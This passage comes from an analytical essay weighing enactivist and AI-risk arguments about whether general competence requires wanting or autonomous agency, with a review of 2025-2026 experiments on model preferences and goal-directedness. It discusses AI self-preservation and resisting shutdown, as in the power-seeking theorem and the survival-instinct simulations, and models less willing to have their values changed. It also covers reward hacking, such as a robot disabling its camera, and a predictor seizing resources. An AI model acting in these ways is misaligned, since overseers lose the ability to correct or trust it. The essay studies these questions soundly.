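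The theorem generalises this counting argument to environments where one choice leaves open a copy of everything the other offers, plus other options. Turner and colleagues illustrate it with the video game *Pac-Man*. Once a ghost catches the player, the game stays on its final screen, whereas a living player can still bring about thousands of different long-run outcomes. Most reward functions therefore favour staying alive, even though most are unrelated to the game's score. The result about avoiding shutdown applies to agents that maximise their long-run average reward.

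Turner and colleagues measure power by how much reward an agent could earn, on average over many reward functions. If every state's reward is a random number between 0 and 1, an agent stuck in one state can expect 1/2, and an agent that can settle in the better of two states can expect 2/3. A dead agent is stuck in one state, so its power is 1/2, although its empowerment is 0. This difference reflects the two explanations of survival, since death in the theorem is one more state that a goal might happen to favour, while for Christov-Moore and colleagues the agent's basic drive is to avoid it.

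The theorem also does not imply that the best policy always gains as much power as possible. Turner and colleagues give an example in which the more powerful position gives access to three final states and a more direct route leads to only two of them. The agent needs the more powerful position only if the third state is best, which happens a third of the time. Similarly, Christov-Moore and colleagues point out that people build up savings and then spend them on an operation. An agent with goals has to use its power at some point, which an agent that only maximised its options would never do.

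Turner and colleagues acknowledge the limits of their theorem. Its agents act optimally and see their whole environment, which real AI systems rarely do, and designers do not pick reward functions at random. The theorem also excludes the twitching robot invented by Rohin Shah, one of Turner's co-authors, because it attaches rewards to states and not to whole histories. Like the coherence arguments, it therefore applies only to agents that already care about outcomes.

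A machine that fitted both accounts would have two separate reasons to resist being switched off. Its users could remove the reason Russell describes by cancelling the task or giving it to another machine, but the drive to survive would remain. This would make the machine harder to control, unless the last part of Christov-Moore and colleagues' derivation is right.

### From control to care

That last part leads from self-maintenance to care for others. Christov-Moore and colleagues suggest that an agent may reuse the model of its own body to understand other agents, so that their interests come to overlap with its own. Agents can also gain control by pooling resources and sharing information. And since every agent in their account will eventually die, it can continue its striving after death by helping others, much as people support causes that will outlast them.

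Understanding another body is not enough to produce care, since a torturer also needs to understand his victim's body. Christov-Moore and colleagues cite simulations by Naoto Yoshida and Kingson Man in which agents helped a partner only when the partner's distress directly affected their own condition, not when they could merely observe it. So the agents came to care in a sense, but only after the researchers had tied their welfare to their partner's.

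The argument from cooperation depends on how much the agents need each other. Christov-Moore and colleagues acknowledge that an agent can also increase its own empowerment by forcing another to serve it. In *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups*, Tristan Shah, Polani and colleagues (2026) tested a similar case by simulating two pendulums connected by a tendon, each acting to maximise its own empowerment. Their method treats each agent's movements as noise that interferes with the other's control over its own future. The pendulums cooperated when they were about equally strong, but a dominance hierarchy formed when one was stronger.

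In another simulation, Shah and colleagues gave the same motive to a flock of 125 agents. The agents split into two bands that moved in opposite directions, whereas flocks in this kind of model usually settle on a shared direction. These systems are too simple to support forecasts about human society, but they show that agents that pursue control over their own futures can end up cooperating, dominating or separating, depending on their relative strength and on how their movements affect each other.

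An AI that was much stronger than people might need them very little. Even if it did need them, it would not be guaranteed to care for them in the way they want. A farmer depends on his cattle and keeps them fed and healthy, but he also fences them in and decides when they die. Interdependence gives the stronger side a reason to keep the weaker side useful, but a reason to leave it free only in some circumstances.

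Designers could instead program a machine to increase someone else's empowerment. Shah and colleagues call this policy altruistic, but whether it does good depends on whom the machine empowers. Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025), in *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, simulated an assistant that moved boxes around a grid to help a user, while a bystander pursued its own goals. The assistant learned to maximise the user's influence over the future, and its objective did not include the bystander. Compared with a reference policy, such as acting at random, the assistant reduced the bystander's influence in 27% to 96% of the randomly generated grids, depending on the conditions. In these simulations, learning to help one person did not lead the assistant to take others into account. More capable assistants did not always do more harm, and Yang and colleagues found that the choice of objective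 mattered a great deal.

### Would it help to make AI more like us?

Cannon also hopes that machines which share our condition will share our concerns. He thinks researchers such as Russell treat alignment, the task of giving AI the values people want it to have, as a matter of stating the objective correctly. Russell proposes machines that are uncertain about what people want, learn it from people's behaviour and let themselves be switched off. Cannon regards this as another way of stating an objective, in which the machine's objective is to find out what its objective is. He wants instead to change what kind of being AI is.

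He argues that what an entity values depends on what is relevant to it, which depends on what kind of being it is. So if AI and people were similar kinds of being, their values would be aligned. He proposes an AI that has a body, lives in a physical and social environment, extends its abilities with tools and has to keep itself alive. Such an AI, he argues, would see why "get rid of the humans" is no solution to climate change without anyone having to rule it out.

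The weak step is the inference that similar beings will have aligned values. Water is relevant to two thirsty people at a nearly empty well for the same reason, and that is why they might fight over it. Cannon concedes that similarity guarantees nothing, noting that human beings, who are very alike, have built nuclear weapons to use against each other. His proposal could still help a machine understand which problem people want it to solve. But it would also give the machine an interest in its own survival, whereas Russell's design tries to tie the machine's objectives to what people want.

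Cannon also notes that the more an AI resembles a human being, the more it may lose the advantages of a tireless machine. This trade-off assumes that a machine quite unlike a living being could be very capable. Cannon accepts the enactivist account of relevance, but he uses it to argue that such a machine would be dangerous, while Jaeger uses it to argue that the machine would not be generally intelligent.

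Kiefer, who worked with Christov-Moore, draws a more reassuring conclusion about digital machines. He argues that in living things, desire comes from the body's own spontaneous activity, which the organism's structure channels but never fully determines. A digital computer has to suppress such fluctuations because they would corrupt its code. He compares the computer to a sign made of flaming letters, whose message depends on where people put the fire and could be written in anything else that glowed. He infers that digital systems have no motivation of their own and are therefore unlikely to become successful "Machiavellian agents".

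He expects them to cheat on their objectives instead. A cleaning robot that loses points whenever it sees a mess may switch off its camera. Kiefer thinks such a machine could have no reason to do otherwise because, like Häggström's paperclip machine, it could judge a new objective only by its present one. A person, by contrast, can sometimes notice that a habit is ruining her life and try to change what she wants.

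But Kiefer's own examples show why this is not very reassuring. He also imagines a system trained to predict its next input, which learns to take over resources so that it receives only inputs that are easy to predict. Such a system would control things people need without having any motivation in his sense. Soares's argument requires only behavioural wanting, which the physics of a computer's circuits does not prevent. Kiefer himself warns against trusting systems that merely appear to have coherent values.

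He would prefer AI that can value things, because only then does it make sense to try to teach it good values. He admits that this could produce self-interested machines, and that the ability to value things doesn't determine which things one values. He says that, on his account, plankton are deeply aligned with human beings. He also recommends great caution about creating complex artificial life.

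Hossaini (2025), in *Modelling the Threat from AI*, thinks that artificial life is the nearer danger, and that it would not have to be intelligent. He argues that intelligence alone does not make anything act, and that bacteria had agency long before anything on Earth could think. Engineers are already working on machines that fuel themselves and learn through their bodies. If such machines could also reproduce, they might spread like an invasive species. He proposes engineering standards that would stop machines from drawing energy directly from their environment, audits of energy use across computer networks to detect agents that nobody designed, and containment plans modelled on epidemic control.

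These standards could rule out some of the machines that Christov-Moore and colleagues want to study, since an agent that maintains itself needs a supply of energy. They see self-maintenance as a possible basis for trust, while Hossaini sees it as the source of the threat. He is right that something can be dangerous without general competence.

One of his examples is a problem for the rest of his argument. He says that viruses, unlike bacteria, are not alive, because they cannot process energy and are inert outside a cell. Yet he lists smallpox, a virus, among the things that cause widespread harm without intelligence. Smallpox killed enormous numbers of people by using the energy and machinery of their cells. A computer program could likewise do great damage while running on electricity that people supplied, and a ban on machines that gather their own energy would not apply to it.

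## What have AI systems of 2025 and 2026 shown about the two arguments?

If judging relevance requires concern, systems with nothing at stake should stop improving at some tasks, most likely those that nobody has defined in advance. Jaeger expects them to fail at common sense, ambiguity and finding new ways to represent a problem. In *Toward Enactive Artificial Intelligence*, Rafiee and Sutton (2026) make a related prediction about systems that learn by watching. A video model that has seen enough traffic lights can predict the order of the colours, but when a light breaks down it "has nothing to fall back on", because it has never learned what anyone could do about it. They expect more from reinforcement learning, in which a system acts and observes the results, although its standard of success still comes from outside the system.

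If the AI-risk theorists are right, systems that get better at long tasks should also get better at returning to their target after a setback, and their choices should become more consistent, since inconsistency is wasteful. Soares also expects these systems to pursue some things their developers did not intend. Neither side attached numbers or dates to its prediction, so no single test score can refute either one, and trends across several generations of models are better evidence.

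### Competence without a body or a stake

The enactivist prediction does worst in mathematics. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the announcement of a model released in 2026, reports that the model scored 98% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a collection of research-level problems, and had already helped solve long-standing open problems in mathematics.

Solving these problems requires judging relevance, although an enactivist might set the results aside on the grounds that mathematics is a small world, where an answer is either right or wrong. Any set of axioms has endless valid consequences, nearly all of them useless for proving a given theorem. Dennett's robot R1D1 failed because it could not tell the useful deductions from the rest. A system that solves nearly all of a set of research-level problems must be picking out relevant steps without examining everything, and by the enactivists' own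 conditions it has no stake in the answers. Concern therefore seems unnecessary for judging relevance to a goal that somebody else has stated clearly. The results do not show whether it is needed when nobody has stated the goal.

Longer tasks also test the prediction. A model's "time horizon" is the time skilled people need for tasks that the model completes half the time. On one well-known set of tasks, the time horizon of the best models doubled about every seven months between 2019 and 2025. If a lack of concern were holding models back, it is hard to see why they improved so steadily when nobody had given them a stake. They could still reach a limit later, but that record shows no sign of one.

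ARC-AGI-3 deliberately tests models in game-like environments that are new to them. GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9% on it. In OpenAI's announcement, Greg Kamradt of the ARC Prize Foundation said that the model used its actions more efficiently than the human baseline on 96% of the levels, and he singled out its ability to explore new environments and learn how to solve them. This is close to what Rafiee and Sutton thought a system without an enactive grasp of the world could not do. However, developers now train such models partly by reinforcement learning, so the result fits Rafiee and Sutton's view that acting matters and counts only against the further view that a system must also have needs.

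The same model is also better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, at using ordinary office software. OpenAI reports that it scored 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, a test of computer use, and took about 40 minutes per task, while GPT-5.6 Sol scored 65.7% and took about 75 minutes.

All these tests have results that somebody can check, which may make the models look more capable than they are. *Tracking difficulty with feature portfolios* argues that a vague two-hour task is plausibly harder for a model than a clean one, so a test made up mostly of clean tasks will overstate what the model can do. *The length of horizons* notes that progress has been similar on the tidier and messier tasks in the set behind the seven-month figure, but that none of those tasks is very messy. Enactivists could still be right about the tasks that such tests leave out.

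### Picking out what matters

Much scientific research has no known answer to check against, so enactivists might reasonably look for failures there. OpenAI found that GPT-5, an earlier model, was useful to scientists but sometimes missed subtleties of a field or made up plausible citations and proofs. It could also follow an unproductive line of reasoning unless somebody corrected it. OpenAI concluded that experts still had to oversee the work. Because OpenAI chose its case studies to illustrate where the model was useful, they do not measure how often it went wrong.

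Enactivists would expect these failures, and a lack of concern could explain some of them. Someone who cares whether a project succeeds is likely to notice when a line of work isn't making progress, and to drop it. Rafiee and Sutton add that language models learn by imitating human writing and cannot judge their own outputs without an external signal. A model like that could not discover that its own standard was mistaken, which Spivak thinks those who care can do.

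But concern does not explain the differences between models. GPT-6 Astra is better and faster at using a computer than GPT-5.6 Sol, even though it has no more at stake. The improvement probably comes from training.

Gaps in training could also explain faults like GPT-5's. A program can check a proof or test a piece of code, so developers can produce as many graded attempts at these tasks as they like. Only experts can judge whether a finding is important, and they are slow and expensive. Models would then improve quickly on tasks that a program can grade and more slowly on others.

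An enactivist could accept all of this and reply that tasks without a ready-made score are the large worlds in which enactivists expected algorithms to fail. Both explanations therefore predict that models will be weak at these tasks. The training explanation is better supported for now, because it also accounts for the differences between models. But GPT-5's faults are compatible with either, and the enactivist explanation would become much stronger if later models kept making the same mistakes after extensive training on expert judgements.

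### Do choices become more consistent?

The first large test of the AI-risk prediction about consistency supported it. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) asked 23 language models to choose between pairs of outcomes from a list of 500, which ranged from receiving a pet parrot to AIs gaining the legal right to own property. The models had to answer "A" or "B", and the researchers swapped the order of the options to cancel out any habit of picking the first.

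Models sometimes answer the same question differently, so Mazeika and colleagues gave each outcome an average utility μ and a variance σ². The probability that a model chooses x over y is then:

P(x over y) = Φ((μₓ − μᵧ) / √(σₓ² + σᵧ²))

Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which turns any number into a probability. If x has an average utility one point higher than y, and each has a variance of 0.5, the formula predicts that the model will choose x about 84% of the time. If the formula fits the model's answers well, a single ranking plus some noise describes its choices.

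The fit improved as models became more capable. Circular preferences, like those of the traveller who paid to return to Memphis, fell to below 1% of sets of three outcomes in the largest models, compared with the 25% expected if a model tossed a coin to decide each pair. Larger models also followed the expected-utility formula more closely. For instance, the value they placed on a Democrat winning the US presidency in 2028 roughly matched the average of the values they placed on individual candidates winning, weighted by likelihood. When they answered open questions in their own words, the largest models named the option with the highest utility more than 60% of the time.

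No developer would have chosen some of the preferences. GPT-4o's answers implied that it would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life. Larger models were also less in favour of having their values changed, though Mazeika and colleagues say this does not show that current models resist such changes. More reassuringly, larger models were generally more averse to gaining power by force.

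Grace's weak version of the coherence argument predicts this trend, but the trend does not confirm her explanation. She expects consistency to grow because inconsistency leads to losses, and the models in the experiment lost nothing by being inconsistent. Mazeika and colleagues suspect that overlapping training text makes different models' values converge, and the same text might also make each model more consistent. A model that has learned from many books how a thoughtful person ranks outcomes could give consistent answers without pursuing any of those outcomes.

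Other researchers have questioned how far the consistency extends. *LLMs Contain Multitudes* (2026) argues that a model's measured preferences change with the setting in which it is deployed. Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, asked six models how much a particular person would pay for various flights, apartments and hotels. If someone would pay $300 for one flight and $200 for another, she should pay $100 to swap the second for the first. The models' figures often failed such checks by large margins, and no single utility function fitted them. But these were estimates of other people's preferences, so they are weak evidence about whether the models have consistent preferences of their own.

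A better test requires a model to act on its choice. In *AI Revealed Preferences*, Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026) had 20 models choose between two tasks and then start the chosen one. When the tasks were questions in the style of the website Quora, more capable models had fewer circular preferences, with a correlation of −0.67. Some models strongly favoured whichever option came first, or whichever came second, and excluding them weakened the correlation to −0.60. For professional tasks, the same exclusion left a correlation of only −0.25, which could easily be chance. More capable models therefore seem to be more consistent when choosing between questions, but it is uncertain whether this holds for professional tasks.

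The models had some odd preferences. They chose the short version of a job over the long one more often when the job was tedious, such as putting words in alphabetical order, than when it was creative, such as writing metaphors. This difference was larger in more capable models. The models also avoided questions to which an honest answer would be unwelcome. The measured effect implies that a model would choose such a question over an otherwise similar one only about one time in seven.

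Developers want models that do tedious work and answer honestly, so Wang and colleagues think training did not aim at these preferences. This gives some support to Soares's claim that models come to want something other than what they were trained to pursue. But the researchers had no access to the models from before the later stages of training, so they could not establish where the preferences came from. Disliking word sorting is also very different from pursuing an outcome despite obstacles.

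### Do preferences motivate anything?

In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) tested whether language models work harder for outcomes they prefer, as people usually do. They first measured the preferences of seven models much as Mazeika and colleagues had, and the rankings predicted about 94% of further choices. They then had each model write essays, grant abstracts, reports on technical failures and translations for a supposed competition. They told it that if its entry won, a sponsor would fund a particular outcome, such as saving 1,000 people from a terminal illness. For each task, the model wrote one version for an outcome it had ranked high and one for an outcome it had ranked low. A panel of other language models then judged the two versions without knowing which was which.

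For comparison, Zhou and Ackerman varied the prompt in three other ways.

| First version written with | Second version written with | How often judges preferred the first |
|---|---|---|
| An outcome the model ranked high | An outcome the model ranked low | 51.2% |
| An appeal to make a strong effort | No appeal | 76.8% |
| A description of the model as "world-class" | A description of the model as "skilled" | 61.2% |
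| A harmful outcome | No outcome | 40.5% |

Promising the models outcomes they preferred made no detectable difference to their work in any of the 28 combinations of model and task, while appealing to them to make an effort clearly helped in 25. They worked no better when the promised outcome was saving 1,000 lives than when it was nothing at all. The models did not simply ignore the imaginary sponsor's promises, since harmful outcomes did affect their work.

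This seriously weakens the case for treating a consistent ranking of outcomes as evidence of behavioural wanting. In Soares's sense, a system wants an outcome only if that outcome shapes what the system does, and these outcomes shaped only what the models chose when asked to choose. The results fit Christiano's view better, since an instruction from the user easily redirected the models' effort. However, Zhou and Ackerman did not test the most advanced models, and their writing tasks were short.

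Their results are compatible with those of Wang and colleagues, whose models were choosing what to do next rather than working toward a distant reward. *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?* (2026) likewise finds that preferences inferred from models' decisions describe their later actions much better than the preferences they state. Researchers who want to predict what a model will do should therefore give more weight to its decisions than to its stated opinions.

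### Do models use the abilities they have?

A model can fail at a task because it lacks the ability or because it does not use it. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, tried to separate the two. Rohin Shah, who invented the twitching robot, was one of the researchers. Their measure compares a model's actual result with the result it could have achieved by making full use of its abilities:

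goal-directedness = (actual result − random result) / (best result within its ability − random result)

Suppose a model has to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks. Choosing blocks at random gives 15 cm on average, the model's measured abilities should allow it to reach 18 cm, and it actually reaches 17 cm. Its score is (17 − 15) / (18 − 15), or about 0.67. A model with weak abilities can therefore score 1 if it uses them fully.

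The models could measure the simulated blocks only with an unreliable instrument. Taking several readings gives a better estimate, and the models did this when estimating a block's height was the whole task. When estimating height was the first step in building a tower, every model took fewer readings, and most built worse towers as a result. Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each block once, wrote that it should probably take multiple measurements, and then continued without taking them. Telling a model to "really go for it" helped a little.

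Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest of the eight models to a perfect score for goal-directedness, but the scores were not strongly related to ability. GPT-4o, for example, was nearly perfect at building a specified arrangement of blocks, yet made poor use of that skill when it also had to work out the arrangement. This is evidence against the idea that competence and the pursuit of goals rise together, but it is limited because the models date from early 2025 or before and the tasks involved at most five blocks. Soares would not expect much wanting from a system that could not yet manage long tasks.

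An enactivist might say that Gemini knew what mattered and did not care. Everitt and colleagues point out that developers may have trained models to keep their answers short and finish promptly, which would have the same effect. An employee who cares about the result can also skip checks when her manager rewards speed.

*Precursors, Proxies, and Predictive Models for Long-Horizon Tasks*, by Brown, Du Toit and colleagues, gives more direct evidence linking persistence to long tasks. They built short, artificial tests of qualities such as persistence and adaptability, and compared models' scores with their results on SWE-bench, a set of real programming problems. A simple test of adaptability, based on developmental psychology, had a correlation of 0.95 with SWE-bench, and three others had correlations above 0.8. Soares's argument predicts such a link, since a system that cannot change its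 approach will not get past obstacles. The results are preliminary, though, and the correlations may arise only because better models do better at everything.

All these tests examine whether a model pursues the goal in its instructions. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) warns that success on them becomes weaker evidence about a system's own objectives as the system improves, because a system with different objectives may find it useful to appear helpful. The results above therefore bear mainly on Soares's claim about steering, and much less on his claim that the target will be wrong.

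### How long tasks go wrong

One way to look for wrong targets is to study whether a model's mistakes point in the same direction. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, gave models the same question at least 30 times and divided their errors into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

A model that always gives the same wrong answer has high bias, and one that gives a different answer each time has high variance. Hägele and colleagues call the share of error that comes from variance "error-incoherence". It measures only whether mistakes repeat, not whether preferences are circular. A system that pursued the wrong goal effectively would have high bias.

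The researchers tested Claude Sonnet 4, two OpenAI models and the Qwen3 family on science questions, programming problems and questions about AI safety. The longer the models reasoned or the more actions they took, the larger the share of their error that came from variance. Longer tasks tend to be harder, so the researchers compared attempts at the same question, splitting them at the median length. The longer attempts were still more erratic, though about as accurate as the shorter ones.

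Model size had mixed effects. Larger Qwen3 models' errors were more systematic on easy questions and tended to be less systematic on the hardest ones, though the trend on the hardest questions was noisy. Hägele and colleagues also trained small networks to imitate a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical surface. As the networks got bigger, their bias fell faster than their variance, meaning that they learned to aim for the lowest point sooner than they learned to reach it reliably.

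Hägele and colleagues conclude that advanced AI is more likely to cause something like industrial accidents than to pursue a wrong goal consistently. For the models they tested, this weakens Soares's claim about wrong targets. It weakens his claim about steering less, because error-incoherence can rise while a model gets better at its task. Suppose a small model has a squared bias of 0.3 and a variance of 0.3, so variance makes up half its error. If a larger model has a squared bias of 0.02 and a variance of 0.08, its failures are more erratic but far fewer, since variance makes up 80% of its error but the total has fallen from 0.6 to 0.1.

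Soares's argument is about what it takes to succeed at long tasks, while these measurements describe what happens when models fail. Hägele and colleagues observe that variance builds up over a long series of steps unless something corrects it. Averaging several attempts reduced it in their experiments, but an agent can't average its attempts once it has deleted a file or sent an email. Developers who want reliable performance on long tasks will have to build or train some other form of correction, and a system that keeps correcting its course towards a result has more behavioural wanting than one that drifts.

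The tests Hägele and colleagues used also had clear correct answers. They worry that if developers reward the wrong thing, that mistake could come to account for most of the remaining error as models improve. A very capable system would then be consistently wrong, as Spivak's machine was when it learned to produce the sound of a heartbeat.

### Giving a network needs

Enactivists can also test their argument by adding needs to a machine and seeing whether it becomes more competent. An early attempt, *Need is All You Need* (Man, Damasio and Neven, 2022), describes a small network that recognises handwritten digits and can change its own learning rate, the size of the adjustment it makes after each example. The digits also served as food. "Eating" a digit from 5 to 9 raised the learning rate, and eating a lower one reduced it. At regular intervals, such as every hundred digits, the network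 calculated how well a copy of itself would do on recent examples if it ate the latest digit, and ate it only if that would help.

The researchers then made the world unstable by repeatedly swapping the labels of two digits, so that, for example, every 0 counted as a 9. When the labels never changed, an ordinary network with a fixed learning rate was slightly more accurate than the network with needs. When a swap came after every hundred digits, the ordinary network did little better than guessing, while the network with needs kept learning. A third network, whose learning rate varied at random, gave very uneven results.

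Man and colleagues attribute the advantage to the network having its own "skin in the game". Their published outline of the program suggests a simpler explanation. The learning rate moves in the direction that matches the network's classification of the digit, even when that classification is wrong, so eating the wrong digit does not poison the network. In effect, each digit supplies a candidate for a small change to the learning rate, and the network accepts changes that improve its accuracy on recent examples. An engineer could program the same adjustment without mentioning food. They also did not compare their network with standard methods that adjust learning during training, such as the widely used ADAM.

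The experiment therefore shows that a learner does better in a changing world if it can adjust how fast it learns, but it does little to strengthen or weaken the enactivist argument. The labels that defined success also came from outside the network, so Froese and Ziemke would deny that the network had a norm of its own.

Later work has made the vulnerability more realistic. In homeostatic reinforcement learning, an agent earns reward by bringing internal quantities, such as its energy, closer to a set level. *Homeostatic Coupling for Prosocial Behavior* (2025) gives the agent a body that recovers less easily when it is in poor condition, as a sick animal does. *Linking Homeostasis to Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reviews such research and describes agents with several needs, each handled by its own learning system, that coped better in complex environments. This is the most encouraging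 result for the idea that needs improve competence. But the benefit might come from dividing the learning into parts, which would work just as well if the parts served somebody else's goals.

Much of the research concerns care for others instead of competence. *The Conditions of Physical Embodiment Enable Generalization and Care* (2025) cites a simulated agent that gave up some of its own freedom of action so that a pet could move around more, after researchers had made the agent take the pet's situation into account. The paper treats such results as support for the view that embodiment leads to both flexible behaviour and care, but the simulations cover a far narrower range of tasks than language models already manage.

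*Synthetic Linguistic Agency* (2026) goes further towards what enactivists have in mind. Its agent has a body, learns how words are useful through social experience, and cannot be restarted if it fails to stay viable. An earlier simulated robot had hunger, thirst and curiosity, and learned made-up words for things that satisfied them, but it did not face a permanent end. Language models learned to use language fluently without any of this, so the project can show that mortality is one route to language, but not that it is the only one.

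Language models sometimes act as if they had needs that nobody built in. In the simulations of *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?* (2025), agents had to find energy to stay alive, and some put their survival ahead of cooperating with others. In one version, the agents could reach a treasure only by crossing a deadly zone, so they had to choose between the task and their survival. The paper calls the results evidence of genuine survival instincts. But some models behaved markedly differently when one sentence added to the prompt told the agent that it was a player in a simulation game. A real need would not depend on such a description, so the agents were probably acting out what their training text associates with danger. That gives enactivists no reason to credit them with concern. AI-risk theorists would care less about the explanation, because an agent that acts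 out a struggle to survive could still do harm if it controlled something important.

In September 2026, *Artificial Id* proposed adding a lasting drive to AI agents. A separate component, the "id", would determine what the agent keeps pursuing, and the rest of the system would work out how. In the experiment, the researchers produced a simple drive through a process like natural selection, in which some variants persisted in an environment and others died out. This design is hard to reconcile with enactivism, which holds that a being's concerns shape what it notices from the start and are not a separate part that someone can attach. The proposal also bears on Soares's argument, because engineers would have less reason to build such a component if ordinary training reliably gave capable systems lasting goals. Their interest in building one suggests that present agents still lack such goals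 and that some developers consider this a defect worth fixing.

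## Do the two arguments make each other more credible?

Jaeger and Soares both say that general competence requires agency, but by agency Soares means behavioural wanting and Jaeger means autonomous agency. A claim becomes more credible when two sources make it independently, but their agreement counts for less if they use the same word for different things. How much this agreement is worth therefore depends on how the claim that competence requires wanting relates to the claim that it requires autonomous agency.

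### Does one conclusion imply the other?

The conclusion that general competence requires autonomous agency seems at first to include the conclusion that it requires wanting. An autonomous agent acts to keep itself going, which is a form of steering. If only autonomous agents could be generally competent, every generally competent system would therefore want something in Soares's sense. The second conclusion does not imply the first, because a system can steer without being an autonomous agent, as a chess program does when it steers reliably towards winning. A proof that competence requires wanting would therefore leave open whether it also requires autonomous agency.

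Refuting the implication would require an autonomous agent that does not steer towards anything. Jaeger mentions some possible counterexamples in a footnote, where he admits that some organisms sacrifice themselves, mostly to benefit their offspring or relatives, and that this explanation does not cover human suicide. A honeybee that stings a badger, for example, usually dies. But she is steering towards the defence of the hive, so her case shows only that autonomous agents do not always steer towards their own survival.

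A bacterium is a harder test. Suppose some chemical set off its sugar sensors but gave it nothing to digest. The bacterium would swim to where the chemical was strongest and starve there. It would still be an autonomous agent, but its steering would fail at the first obstacle its ancestors had never met. Autonomous agency therefore guarantees only a weak form of wanting, not the persistence of someone who gets a bridge built even when the steel is late. An enactivist would need Soares's argument about long tasks to show that competent systems have that persistence.

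The implication also gives AI-risk theorists less support than they might hope. Jaeger holds that no program can be an autonomous agent. If he is right about this as well as about competence, there will never be a generally competent program. "All generally competent programs want things" would then be true only because no such programs exist. The implication would support Soares's claim only for people and animals, where nobody disputed it.

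Some support does run in the other direction, from Soares to Jaeger, but it is easy to overrate. Suppose a reader starts with these probabilities:

- 20% that competence requires autonomous agency, and so wanting too
- 40% that it requires wanting but not autonomous agency
- 40% that it requires neither

If Soares convinces her completely that competence requires wanting, she must drop the last possibility. The other two keep their ratio of one to two, so they rise to about 33% and 67%. Jaeger's conclusion becomes more probable, even though Soares's argument does not mention life or bodies. But Soares's own view, that competence requires wanting and nothing more, is still twice as probable. His argument gives her no reason to move from his view to Jaeger's.

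### Where the premises agree and where they conflict

The most important premise the arguments share is that doing well is relative to ends. Enactivists apply it to picking out facts, and AI-risk theorists to choosing actions.

The two arguments differ on whether a system's goals can come from outside it. Jaeger thinks they can't, and Rafiee and Sutton regard reinforcement learning's reliance on an outside standard of success as a weakness. For Soares, it makes no difference who decided that a bridge should be built.

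The two sides disagree about whether goals supplied from outside are enough for general competence, and each side's answer weakens the other's argument. If such goals are enough, the enactivist argument does not show that competence requires autonomous agency. If they are not, training a program on a score that someone else chose will never produce the competence that Soares expects, and he has much less to fear. A reader therefore cannot accept all the premises of both arguments.

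They also disagree about whether a system's material matters. Jaeger says living and nonliving matter differ in organisation, not composition. On this view, other materials might work in principle, but a program that can be moved between computers would not. Kiefer gives the physics even more weight. He thinks real motivation needs "mortal computation", in which the software is lost when its hardware fails. AI-risk theorists usually judge a system by what it does, whatever it runs on.

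Ma and Narayanan (2026) take a position between the two in *Intelligence Requires Grounding But Not Embodiment*. They define intelligence as having four properties: motivation, the ability to predict, an understanding of causes, and learning from experience. They argue that a system without a body can have all four as long as it has grounding, meaning roughly that something connects its internal states to the things they are about. They agree with Soares that a body is unnecessary, and with the enactivists that intelligence involves motivation, though only because their definition includes it.

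Even writers who want AI to become more enactive have not settled what the material requirement would be. Rafiee and Sutton ask whether self-maintenance in an artificial agent would mean maintaining its battery, its hardware or its learned skills, and whether a program with access to tools would count as having a body. If maintaining learned skills were enough, a program that detected its skills decaying and practised them might qualify, and much of the conflict over material would disappear. Jaeger would not accept this, because the computer would keep running whether or not the program practised.

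### Adding up the evidence

Bayes' theorem gives a way to calculate how much two arguments are worth together. The likelihood ratio of a piece of evidence is how many times more probable that evidence is if a conclusion is true than if it is false. When two pieces of evidence are independent, the rule is:

odds afterwards = odds beforehand × first likelihood ratio × second likelihood ratio

The numbers in this example are only illustrative. We start with even odds, or 1 to 1, that general competence requires behavioural wanting. The evidence is that a careful reader finds an argument convincing. We assume she would find Soares's argument convincing 90% of the time if the conclusion were true and 30% of the time if it were false, a ratio of 3. For the enactivist argument, we assume 80% and 40%, a ratio of 2.

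If the arguments are independent, she would find both convincing 0.9 × 0.8 = 72% of the time if the conclusion were true, and 0.3 × 0.4 = 12% of the time if it were false. The ratio is 6, so the odds become 6 to 1, a probability of about 86%.

But both arguments depend on a shared premise, and if it is wrong, it could mislead her about both. Her chance of finding both convincing when the conclusion is false would then be higher than 12%. If it were 18%, and her chance of finding both convincing when the conclusion is true stayed at 72%, the odds would be 4 to 1, or 80%. At 24%, the odds would be 3 to 1, the same as Soares's argument would have given her alone.

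Both arguments assume that success is relative to ends, but this premise is very hard to doubt, so sharing it does little to weaken them. A bigger worry is that both draw their examples from living things. Jaeger reasons from organisms, and Yudkowsky and Soares reason from beavers and natural selection. Until recently, everything with general competence was alive, so competence, wanting and self-maintenance always came together. *What General Intelligence Requires* (2026) describes how scarcity shaped human intelligence. Limited calories constrained the size of the brain, and physical vulnerability made people cautious and affected how they plan. The paper leaves open whether an AI that developed with plentiful computation lacks part of general intelligence or has a different kind. If machines are different enough from animals, generalising from animals could mislead both sides for the same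 reason.

The product of 3 and 2 also applies only to the conclusion about wanting, and even there the 2 is probably too high. The enactivist argument could support that conclusion by appealing to autonomous agency, but the success of recent AI systems with nothing at stake has made that appeal doubtful. The argument also makes a more modest claim, that a competent system needs ends of some kind to judge relevance. That claim is sound and could support the conclusion too, but Soares's argument already contains it, so it shouldn't be counted twice. On these invented numbers, the right odds are therefore closer to 3 to 1 than to 6 to 1.

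For the conclusion about autonomous agency, by contrast, the enactivist argument would count in full. Soares's argument would help only by making it less likely that competence requires no wanting at all, as in the example of the reader who starts at 20%.

### Three claims that cannot all be true

The conflict between the premises is easiest to see in three claims. Any two of them imply that the remaining one is false.

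| Claim | Jaeger | Soares | Christov-Moore and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| General competence requires autonomous agency | Accepts | Rejects | Lean towards accepting |
| Software cannot have autonomous agency | Accepts | Need not decide | Reject |
| Software can be generally competent | Rejects | Accepts | Accept, at least for agents that can die |

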